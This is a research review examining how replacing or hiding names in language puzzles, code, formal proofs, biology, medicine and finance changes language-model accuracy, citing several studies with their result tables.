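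Averaged over all the models, scores fell by 59 points on a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one. On the harder levels, the drop tended to grow with the language's number of speakers. The larger drops could come from losing knowledge of the language or from seeing unfamiliar strings, because respelling a language that models have read a lot of, such as Italian, causes both. A language with few speakers was already unfamiliar before it was respelled.

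Khouja and colleagues tested token splitting by giving Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, the same puzzles with dashes between the letters or with every letter as its own token, but this experiment doesn't settle the matter either.

| How the model received the text | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% |

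Neither change raised the scores, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that token splitting is not the main cause of the drop. But dashes also hide familiar words, and with dashes the gap between the two spellings shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6. One would expect this if the original spelling helps because the model recognises its words, whether it then uses their meaning or just reads them more easily. The scores were also so low that they left little room for a difference.

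A last experiment suggests that finding the rules is a large part of the difficulty. For two puzzles, the researchers added to the prompt a written guide to the solution steps, based on the original spelling. Four models' average score on the respelled versions rose from 66% to 76%. The guide would not have helped if the models had been unable to read the new words at all, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong with it.

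## Can models read code and formal proofs whose identifiers mean nothing?

Strong models can usually predict what a program will output after all its names have changed. They are much worse at saying what the program is for, because often its purpose was clear only from the names. On simple formal proofs, reasoning models show no clear loss of accuracy. Code and proofs also give a cleaner test than respelled languages, because a computer can run a program under both sets of names or check a proof line by line, whereas experts had to judge whether a respelled puzzle was still solvable.

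### One function with two sets of names

Programmers call the names of functions and variables identifiers. This function calculates the fee for a library book that someone has kept for more than 14 days:

```python
def late_fee(days, rate):
    if days <= 14:
        return 0
    return (days - 14) * rate
```

With neutral placeholders, it becomes:

```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    if v1 <= 14:
        return 0
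    return (v1 - 14) * v2
```

For 20 days at a rate of 3, both versions return 18. Renaming changes what a program does only in a few cases, such as when the program prints the name of one of its own functions. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) therefore rename only identifiers that the code itself defines, and leave out cases where a name could affect what the program does.

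Renaming identifiers leaves words such as "if" and "return" unchanged, because they belong to the programming language. Changing those words changes the rules of the language. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) found that replacing them with unfamiliar words lowered accuracy by a median of 32 points.

### What code is for and what it outputs

Nothing in the renamed function shows that it deals with library books rather than overtime pay or parking charges, and better reasoning cannot settle which. But its four lines are enough to work out that inputs of 20 and 3 give 18. Getting the output wrong is therefore stronger evidence of poor reasoning than describing the code poorly, which may only reflect missing information.

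Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested both skills using two sets of programs. ClassEval resembles everyday software and consists of classes (bundles of related functions), while LiveCodeBench contains solutions to competition problems. To test the first skill, they had models summarise the code and GPT-4o grade each summary against a reference. The table shows the grades out of 100.

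| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Competition code, original names | Competition code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 59 | 73 | 70 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87 | 72 | 88 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88 | 77 | 84 | 78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86 | 66 | 78 | 78 |

GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper when the class had its original names. After renaming, it described line by line how the code changed a grid and never mentioned the game. Such a description can be accurate and still get a low grade, because the reference describes the code's purpose.

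Changing or removing names hurts performance less on competition code because those names carry little information. Its variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval. The code's steps can also reveal its purpose. For example, a function that makes each letter match its counterpart at the other end of a word is clearly making a palindrome.

To test the second skill, the researchers had the same models predict outputs for 37 of the more complex classes and 96 of the more complex competition programs, with the names replaced in four ways. The table gives the average share of correct first answers across the four models.

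| Names | Example | Classes | Competition code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85% | 90% |
| Neutral placeholders | var1, method1 | 81% | 83% |
| Lookalike strings | rows of l's and 1's | 76% | 76% |
| Terms from another field | adrenaline_fd | 83% | 81% |
| Misleading names | compute_max for a sum | 81% | 87% |

All four kinds of renaming lowered the averages, although the program's logic was the same. The smaller differences are uncertain, since a single class changes the score by 2.7 points. It is harder to dismiss larger drops, such as Llama 4 Maverick's from 80% to 56% on competition code with lookalike strings and DeepSeek V3's from 90% to 69% on classes.

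Lookalike strings did the most damage on average, probably because they are so easy to confuse.

The researchers suspected that familiar names also help models recall outputs from their training text. To check, they gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On competition code, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, five times with lookalike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama did it nine, five and three times.

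Names seem to trigger some recall, but losing that recall explains little of the drop in accuracy. Misleading names reduced GPT-4o's recall the most but lowered its accuracy by less than a point, while lookalike strings reduced recall less and lowered accuracy by 14 points.

### Newer models

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer models on CRUXEval, a public set of short Python functions. They replaced the identifiers with ordinary words that are common as names in real projects but were unlikely to fit these functions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at predicting the outputs fell from 99% to 98%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99% to about 76%.

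GPT-5.2's drop probably has little to do with names. Its score fell to a similar level when the researchers kept the names and rearranged the code or added useless lines. It fell to 80% when they changed only the inputs. Most likely, GPT-5.2 remembered many answers to the public benchmark, and almost any change made them harder to recall or no longer correct. The researchers also used each model's default settings, which may have limited how much GPT-5.2 reasoned.

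Renaming matters even less when a model can run the code. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, security puzzles that require recovering a hidden string from a Python program. The models still succeeded in 96% of attempts when the code had new identifiers and random comments throughout. Earlier models could already solve these puzzles, so the effect might be larger on harder ones.

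Renaming may do more harm in cluttered code. When the researchers inserted useless loops, conditions, functions and comments, the success rate was 64% with the original names and 56% with new ones. The margins of error overlap, but the drop is consistent with the game study by Świechowski and colleagues, where renaming did more harm as models had more to keep track of.

### Names that describe a different program

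A misleading name can change a model's description of code without changing its prediction of the output. Shen and colleagues put identifiers from one program into another. The models' answers often shifted towards what the borrowed names suggested, and neither different prompts nor further training removed the problem. The effect was smaller when models had to identify a variable's type, such as text or number, and nearby code made the type clear. The study used old models, the best known of which were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

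In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn deliberately obscured JavaScript back into readable code. One program simulated objects that push each other apart, but it stored the strength of the push under the name "attraction". Claude kept the wrong name in all 12 runs of one experiment, although nine of the prompts told it to check the names. Yet its comments correctly described the force as repulsion in most of the runs where Guzmán Lorenzo checked them.

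Claude evidently understood the calculation despite keeping the wrong name. It may have interpreted the task as recovering the original text, including the wrong names. When the prompt instead asked for a fresh implementation, it kept the wrong name in only one of five runs. The study covers just two programs, and its author knew which names were wrong when judging the comments.

### People and models on the same programs

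Programmers who want to hide how their code works often change its control flow, the order in which its parts run, as well as its names. In control-flow flattening, they cut a program into pieces and put them in a loop, where a counter decides which piece runs next. The library function might become:

```python
def late_fee(days, rate):
    step = 0
    while True:
        if step == 0: step = 1 if days <= 14 else 2
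        elif step == 1: return 0
        elif step == 2: return (days - 14) * rate
```

It still returns 18 for 20 and 3, but the reader now has to keep track of "step" as well.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with the 50 computer science students mentioned earlier, whose scores fell modestly under renaming. The students and models predicted the outputs of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. The table shows scores for the students and the two strongest models, both reasoning models.

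| Version of the code | All students | Most experienced students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 40% | 64% | 45% |
| Uninformative names | 39% | 44% | 64% | 44% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 56% | 52% | 34% |
| Flattened control flow | 34% | 40% | 57% | 38% |
| Flattened and renamed | 31% | 38% | 56% | 33% |

Uninformative names made almost no difference to either model. Misleading names hurt both models more than flattening did, whereas flattening hurt students as a group more than misleading names did. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss from misleading names came from the ten JavaScript functions, where its score fell from 58% to 38%. In Python, its score fell from 70% to 65%.

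The most experienced students appear to do better with misleading names, and the researchers suggest that these students rely more on structure. But the difference could easily be chance, since the percentages match 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones.

The table is also a poor basis for judging whether students or models did better, because each model's score averages 25 runs under various prompts, some of which limited how much it could write. Comparing which tasks were hard for each group is more useful. The four reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, while the other three models showed almost no such pattern.

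Whether renaming or flattening lowers scores more can depend on the benchmark. In *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), renaming lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 40% on one benchmark, while flattening lowered it only to 73%. On another benchmark, renaming lowered the model's score from 83% to 75%, and flattening lowered it to 68%.

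### Arithmetic under random names

Formal proofs leave even less room for guessing. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, rejects any proof with an invalid step. The Natural Number Game teaches Lean by having players build up arithmetic from a few basic rules. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) scrambled the names in 68 of the game's theorems to make the Obfuscated Natural Number Game. The table shows how two rules and a theorem might look, where "succ" means the next number.

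| | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | add_zero: a + zero = a | vq8t: a ⊗ m3xe = a |
| Second rule | add_succ: a + succ b = succ (a + b) | hzp1: a ⊗ w9ku b = w9ku (a ⊗ b) |
| Theorem to prove | zero_add: zero + n = n | jd2w: m3xe ⊗ n = n |

The proof works by induction, which means proving the theorem for the starting number and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. For the starting number, rule vq8t gives m3xe ⊗ m3xe = m3xe. For the next number, rule hzp1 turns m3xe ⊗ w9ku n into w9ku (m3xe ⊗ n), which equals w9ku n because we assumed that m3xe ⊗ n = n. None of these steps requires knowing that ⊗ means addition.

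Li's prompts contained all the definitions and earlier theorems that a proof could use. There were six levels of scrambling, from λ = 0 (the original names) to λ = 1 (completely random ones). The chance of replacing each character was

P = λ^2.5

so the levels between the two extremes replaced about 2%, 10%, 28% and 57% of characters. Li also inserted and deleted some characters. At the lowest of these levels, an eight-character name such as add_comm has an 87% chance of keeping all its original characters, ignoring deletions.

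Each model attempted every theorem five times at each level. All five models took longer with scrambled names, but only two showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing differences between levels at least as large as those observed if scrambling had no effect.

| Model | p-value for accuracy | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
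| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 | No |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 | No |

Li concludes that the three reasoning models kept the same accuracy, while Claude and GPT-4o relied partly on familiar names.

### What 68 theorems can show

The results make a collapse like GPT-4's in Mystery Blocksworld very unlikely for the three reasoning models, but they do not rule out a smaller change in accuracy. Suppose scrambling makes a model fail six theorems it used to prove and lets it prove two it used to fail, a net loss of four out of 68, or about 6 percentage points. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time. Testing each theorem five times does not increase the number of theorems in the sample.

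The contrast between the two groups of models is also weaker than it looks. The p-values for GPT-4o and GPT-5 fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold but are not far apart, and Li did not test whether scrambling affected one more than the other. With a strict correction for running five tests, only Claude's result remains significant.

Li's test may have missed a small loss. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, rewrote 488 Lean problems into about 5,700 equivalent statements, some of which also had new variable names. On its first attempt, a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with written reasoning, proved 67% of the original problems in one half of the set and 63% of the rewritten ones. In the other half, its success rate fell from 58% to 53%. A similar loss in Li's test would be about three of the 68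 theorems. Most of the changes went beyond renaming, so these results do not measure the effect of names alone.

### Partly scrambled names

Li also found that partly scrambled names sometimes lowered accuracy more than completely random ones. Li suggests that what remains of a familiar name distracts the model from the logic. If "add_comm" becomes "adq_comm", for instance, the resemblance may lead a model to write "add_comm", and Lean will reject the proof because no theorem has that name.

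This finding is tentative because it appeared occasionally, not as a steady trend. Each level also seems to have used a single set of scrambled names, so one unusually confusing set could produce the same result. Testing several sets at each level would show whether partial scrambling itself causes the harm. Counting how often models mistakenly wrote the original name would test the explanation directly.

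## What is lost in biology, medicine and finance, where names carry knowledge?

Hiding the names in a scientific, medical or financial question mainly deprives a model of facts. Unlike a formal proof, a question about a gene rarely states everything a solver needs to know about the gene. But hiding names can also be useful. When AI agents had data to analyse, hiding the gene names made them much more likely to follow the data and barely lowered their accuracy.

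### Self-contained and knowledge-dependent tasks

A task is self-contained if its text contains everything that someone with general skills, such as logic and arithmetic, needs to answer it. It is knowledge-dependent if the answer also relies on facts that the text leaves out. "Can a patient who takes warfarin safely take aspirin?" is knowledge-dependent, and nobody could answer it if the drugs were called "drug A" and "drug B". If the prompt adds that both drugs make bleeding more likely and that patients should not combine two such drugs, the question becomes self-contained, and renaming the drugs removes nothing needed to answer it.

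In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) measured how much this difference matters. They describe how a drug works as a chain of effects. For example, a drug might block a protein that promotes inflammation, which causes a disease. They then changed or added a link and asked the model what would follow. In this example, they might say that the protein no longer affects inflammation in certain patients and ask whether the drug would still help them. In one condition the prompt included the original chain, and in the other the model had to recall it.

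| Model | Model recalls the chain | Prompt includes the chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 63% | 92% |
| o3 | 71% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 94% |

The altered link and the question were the same in both conditions, so most of the errors in the middle column probably came from recall rather than from following the chain. The gap was largest when a link was removed from the middle of a chain, where OpenAI's o3 answered correctly 15% of the time from memory and 96% of the time with the chain in the prompt.

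The answer key accounts for some of that gap. When a middle link was missing or reversed, models most often answered that the drug would be only partly blocked, which was scored as wrong. In at least one case the model was right, because the drug had another route to the disease that was missing from the researchers' database. Including the chain in the prompt also shows the model which routes to consider.

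A drop in score after renaming therefore means something different on a knowledge-dependent task than in Mystery Blocksworld. It shows how much of the original score relied on the names, but not whether the model could have reasoned about the same facts if the prompt had supplied them. Anyone who disguises a request faces the same limit, because hiding a substance's name also keeps the model from using information from its training about that substance.

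### Gene names against the data

A biology study most clearly separates what AI agents already know from the evidence they are given. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, October 2026) gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies, along with the data files. Single-cell data record how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. The agents could write and run code but could not access the web.

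For each question, Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data. In the first, they shuffled the cells and genes but kept the evidence intact. In the second, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in the third, they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They confirmed every edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance.

One question is which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and the other options are PDGFRB, TRDN and PAX7. Zhang and Li either deleted PECAM1 from the data to withdraw the evidence, or swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell to reverse it, so that PAX7 appeared to be the marker.

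All 16 runs, from six agents, answered correctly with the original data. After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". After the swap, only five of the 16 runs changed their answer to PAX7.

Across all 18 questions, agents based on three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% with only the question and a short background, so the data added just 12 percentage points. Zhang and Li also calculated an evidence-grounded accuracy, which credits a correct answer only if the agent changes its answer or reports that the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and also follows the evidence when it is reversed. The Claude agents scored 41% on this measure.

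Chance variation explains little of this, because shuffling the data changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did. When the evidence pointed to another option, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The most accurate agents did not rely most on evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31%, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 answered 87% correctly and had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 56%.

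But a model can sensibly keep a well-established answer when a file contradicts it. In one test, Zhang and Li edited the data so that RHO, the gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be active in the cone cells instead. Sonnet concluded that the RHO column was mislabelled and used background knowledge of biology to answer "rods". A biologist might well do the same, and the data were in fact wrong. The tendon question is also about which marker researchers used, and editing a file doesn't change that.

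Zhang and Li reply that most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions. Distrust of implausible data is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

### When hiding a name helps

To test whether prior knowledge was interfering, Zhang and Li replaced each gene name in ten of the questions with a code such as G21386, which they used consistently in the data, question, options and background. The table shows the averages for the three Claude models.

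| Measure | Gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without the data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Whether renaming hurt accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the agents had the data they needed. Without the data, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the data, it fell by only three points, which could easily be chance. The same models, answering the same questions, kept 31% of their original accuracy without the data and 97% with it.

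The rise from 58% to 93% shows how a name can interfere with reasoning. The name PECAM1 prompts the agent to recall a ready answer, which competes with what the data show, much as the familiar base-ten answer, 83, competes with 84 in base nine. When a code replaces the name, the agent has to rely on its analysis. The two GPT-5.6 agents showed a similar rise, from 53% each to 93% and 87%. The result also held after excluding the one question whose source study the models still recognised from its background.

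Two points make the explanation less certain. If a remembered answer always competed with the data, agents should have followed reversed evidence less often on questions they could answer without data. But across the full set of questions, they followed it slightly more often (62% of runs versus 57%). Codes also prevent an agent from noticing that a swap is biologically odd, so some of the improvement may come from agents having no reason to be suspicious rather than from better use of evidence.

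Codes helped less when the evidence was missing. Agents still chose the original answer often enough to earn 52% of the benchmark's credit, down from 79% with gene names. They typically checked the three genes that remained in the data, found that none fitted, and chose the fourth by elimination. Elimination is a reasonable way to answer a test question, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could have made the discovery.

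### Predicting diseases without gene names

Hiding gene names did far more damage in *GenoMorph* (Halder, Ghosh and colleagues, September 2026), in which models had to name the disease caused by a genetic variant. Every model received a written question, and some also received the DNA sequence around the variant. The anonymised version replaced the name of each gene or other molecule with a symbol throughout, so BRCA1 might become gene_1.

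| Model | Has the DNA? | Original names | Symbols | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 61% | 13% | 21% |
| Gemini | No | 70% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3, trained on the task | No | 89% | 49% | 55% |
| BioReason | Yes | 91% | 60% | 67% |
| GenoMorph | Yes | 98% | 95% | 97% |

GPT-4o and Gemini had no DNA to use when the names were removed, so their drop is almost no evidence of how well they reason. BioReason's drop is more informative because it had the DNA and still lost 30 points, even though GenoMorph's score suggests that the sequences and training examples contained enough to answer nearly every question. An early version of GenoMorph also fell, from 93% to 56%, even though it could read the DNA, and it recovered most of the loss only after further training.

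Halder and colleagues, who designed both GenoMorph and the anonymised test, conclude that GenoMorph reasons through biological pathways instead of recalling which genes go with which diseases. The test does not establish this, because each gene keeps the same symbol in training and testing. A model can therefore learn that gene_1 goes with a certain disease, just as it could learn this about BRCA1. That may be how the trained Qwen3 model reached 49% with no DNA.

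A DNA sequence can identify a gene, just as a name can. A model might learn to connect a familiar sequence with a disease without working out anything about the pathway between them. Testing with new symbols and genes that never appeared in training would prevent the model from relying on familiar names or sequences.

### Brand names and unnamed diseases

Many medicines have both a generic name and a brand name, such as paracetamol and Panadol, so a drug can be renamed without, in principle, removing information. *Language Models Are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant et al., 2024) found that models' scores fell when brand names replaced generic ones. The answer to a medical question doesn't depend on which name it uses, so the models must have had trouble connecting the brand names with what they knew about the drugs. These models date from 2024 or earlier,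 and the finding may not hold for current ones.

Mohan and Karaletsos found no loss from hiding disease names. They asked GPT-4o to explain how a drug treats a disease for 1,000 drug-disease pairs, and mixed in another 1,000 pairs in which the drug was not a known treatment. GPT-4o scored 92% when they named the disease and 93% when they called it "a new disease" and listed the proteins or processes directly linked to it, an average of 1.2 per disease.

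This is weak evidence that names don't matter. The drug kept its name, and the description of the disease pointed towards the answer. The score also counted only whether GPT-4o gave a mechanism, not whether the mechanism was correct. When Mohan and Karaletsos compared the mechanisms with those in their database, half of the intermediate steps matched when the disease was unnamed, compared with 37% when it was named. They think GPT-4o could tell from the description which of several accounts of the mechanism they wanted. The result is better evidence that a few relevant facts can make up for a missing name.

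### What the form of a drug name reveals

An unfamiliar drug name can still indicate what kind of drug it is, because the World Health Organization standardises many name endings. The ending "-cillin", for instance, marks a group of antibiotics. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rely on these endings by comparing results for invented drugs with a real ending, such as "dimicillin", and with an invented one, such as "dimiglimto".

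All ten models in the study, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, could answer that the drug did not exist. Real drug-name endings still made models more likely to choose the matching class of drug or to discuss the invented drug as if it were real. Some models did this even with "tablecillin". But the effect varied a lot between endings, and few endings had a consistent effect across all the invented beginnings.

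Mo and colleagues then measured how much models rely on the endings of real names. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the correct description of a drug. The ending's share is

(p(real ending only) − p(neither part real)) / (p(full name) − p(neither part real))

Suppose p is 0.9 for "ampicillin", 0.7 for "dimicillin" and 0.1 for "dimiglimto". The ending then accounts for (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of what the model gets from the name. The researchers also calculated a share for the beginning of each name and another for what only the full name provides.

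They applied this method to 653 real drugs and three models with seven billion parameters. The table shows what mattered most when a model had to choose the right description from a list.

| Main source of the answer | OLMo-3 | Qwen2.5 | Meditron3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 120 | 206 | 204 |
| Full name | 115 | 157 | 152 |
| Beginning, or a mixture | 34 | 40 | 55 |
| No reliable effect of the name | 384 | 250 | 242 |

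The ending of a drug's name is a good guide to the drug's class but a poor guide to facts about that particular drug. OLMo-3 chose the right description for 87% of the drugs in the first row and 88% of those in the second. But when it answered open questions about antazoline, it described the mechanism of naphazoline, a different drug with the same ending.

Users would rarely learn that an answer rested on the ending of a drug's name. In 70 cases where the ending drove the choice for a real drug, the models mentioned it in their explanations only one to three times. The models were small, and Mo and colleagues could not apply their method to the leading commercial ones because it requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

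An experimenter who wants to remove only what a model knows about a specific drug has to decide what to do with the ending of the drug's name, which can indicate the type of drug. Replacing "ampicillin" with a random string removes both the model's knowledge of ampicillin and the clue that it is an antibiotic. Replacing it with "dimicillin" leaves the clue, and replacing it with an invented name that ends like a blood-pressure drug would add a false one.

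The ordinary meaning of a name can also mislead a model. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked older and mostly small models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. The models often took the ingredients from the name, which can be wrong. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. When the models were asked whether a list of ingredients was right, they scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia to the prompt raised the accuracy of one small general-purpose model to 82%. As with the drug mechanisms, supplying the facts made the name less important.

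### Why financial researchers hide company names

In finance, researchers hide names to keep models from recalling how the events they are forecasting turned out. Researchers usually test a forecasting method on past events, so they can compare its predictions with what happened. But a language model's training data may include those outcomes, which would make its forecasts look better than they could have been at the time. This problem is called look-ahead bias.

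On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3 70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the rise. The model put the probability that the shares had gone up at more than 99.9%.

Across many companies, the model's tendency to commit to an answer of this kind fell almost to zero for dates after December 2023, when its training text ended. For earlier dates, its forecasts from news headlines predicted the next day's share prices better where its recall was stronger. The link between forecast and return was about a third stronger when the recall measure was one standard deviation higher.

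Forecasts of past events looked better with the company's name hidden in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023), even though hiding it should reduce this recall and could therefore have made them look worse. Less recall should also make such a test fairer. Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company, then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. In another version, they replaced the names of the company and its products with "Blahblahblah".

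The table shows the average daily return in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021.

| Headlines | Period | Company named | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| Collected from the web | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 |
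| Collected from the web | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant at the 5% level. Glasserman and Lin argue that knowledge of what happened next can only raise returns, so something else about the names must have lowered them by more. They call this the distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's analysis of the news. They expected it to be stronger for large companies, which appear more often in a model's training data. The Thomson Reuters headlines cover only members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

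One of their examples suggests that recall and distraction are hard to separate. When a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified it as bad news for Allergan. With Allergan's name hidden, GPT-3.5 classified it as good news, and the shares rose by 6%. The deal collapsed six months later, and Allergan's shares fell by 15%. GPT-3.5 may have recalled the collapse and therefore made the wrong forecast for the next day.

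### The context that a company name provides

A company's name can also be necessary for understanding news about it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a firm that lays off 10,000 people. This may be a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but at a profitable technology company it may show that managers are controlling costs. Anonymisation turns both announcements into "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so a model can no longer tell them apart.

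To measure this loss without look-ahead bias, the researchers used 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls held after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. The model estimated the risk that S&P would downgrade each company's credit rating within a year. With intact transcripts, a one-standard-deviation increase in its estimate went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. The figure was 4.7 points when placeholders replaced names and numbers, and 4.9 points when a language model hid the identifying details and, where necessary, rephrased the text.

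Estimates from the intact and anonymised transcripts were still similar, with a correlation of about 0.90. But the anonymised estimate added no detectable information to the intact one. The pattern was broadly the same with GPT-4o and o3-mini, although GPT-4o's anonymised estimate may have added a little.

Company names account for only part of the loss, because the procedure also hid financial figures, dates, places and people. Restoring only the numbers, or only the names of companies and people, recovered more of the original estimate than restoring places, but neither recovered all of it.

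Wu, Yang and colleagues also asked the model to quote the passage behind each of ten judgements about credit risk. They attribute about 41% of the loss to cases where the model found different reasons for concern, or none, in the anonymised text, and the other 59% to cases where it quoted the same passage but judged the risk differently. The remaining words were thus harder to interpret without the removed details.

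These results are compatible with the evidence of look-ahead bias from Gao and colleagues. In the credit study, estimates from intact transcripts predicted downgrades no better before the training cutoff than after it, so recall seems to have played little part. GPT-4o-mini may have remembered few downgrades, whereas a tripling of Kodak's share price was widely reported. So if hiding names makes a forecast worse, a researcher can't assume that the original forecast relied on memory.

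The conflict with Glasserman and Lin is harder to resolve. When Wu, Yang and colleagues repeated their test on news headlines, the original headlines predicted share returns better than the anonymised ones. Their models were newer than GPT-3.5 and may be less easily distracted by a famous name. They also hid far more than the company and its products. Hiding only the company's name from a current model, in headlines written after the model was trained, would help to show which difference matters.

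## Do models solve the renamed problem or recognise the original?

Models do both, and we can rarely tell which from a correct answer alone. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the familiar task, but it kept about the same share of its original score on tasks it showed no sign of recognising. The difference matters most for problems with no familiar original, where recognition cannot help.

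### Two routes to a correct answer

In the stress test by Obadinma and Zhu, DeepSeek-R1 solved a version of Blocksworld in which "fragilebottles" meant that one block is on another and "glowingspork" meant stacking them. The published parts of its reasoning never mention blocks. R1 lists what each action requires and changes, identifies glowingspork as a way to create the fragilebottles fact it needs, and finds three earlier actions that make glowingspork possible. This is the direct route, in which a model follows the stated rules using the new symbols.

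A model could instead map the four actions to picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking, which behave the same way. It could then solve the task as ordinary Blocksworld and translate the plan back into the new names.

A model that recognises a renamed problem can usually recall a method but rarely a finished answer, because researchers usually write new tasks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld with a well-known strategy, putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch. It still had to work out the steps for the particular blocks, so one answer can involve both recognising the original problem and solving the new one.

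A model could succeed on a familiar task with new names either by solving it directly or by recognising the original, but the two methods should give different results on a task with a new structure. A model that solves the task directly should do about as well on invented rules as on equally complex familiar rules under random names, while one that relies on recognition should do worse on the invented rules. It might also treat the task as the nearest familiar one, as models did when they gave the original solution to a trivial version of the river-crossing puzzle. However, few tasks are new in every respect. An invented puzzle may still require finding a path through a network, a problem models have encountered many times.

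### Gemini's losses with and without recognition

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on planning tasks in which random strings replaced the names. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. The table shows the total number of tasks that four models solved in each group, before and after renaming.

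| Model | Domains Gemini 3.1 Pro identified | Retained share | Domains it did not identify | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 93% | 141 → 134 | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 87% | 128 → 112 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 59% | 132 → 109 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 24% | 107 → 81 | 76% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in each group. If it had needed to identify a domain to solve its tasks, its score should have dropped sharply in the four domains it never identified. Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that recall of familiar domains cannot fully explain its performance.

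Recognition may still have helped Gemini, despite the equal losses. GPT-5 and R1 lost far more in the domains that Gemini identified, so random names may do more harm there, and Gemini might have lost more too if it had not recognised those domains. Alternatively, Gemini might be better than the other two models at keeping track of unfamiliar names. The recognition findings cover only Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they do not show whether GPT-5 and R1 identified the same domains.

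The two groups also differ in difficulty. With the original names, Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban. A model may still solve easy tasks when the description is harder, whether or not it recognises them.

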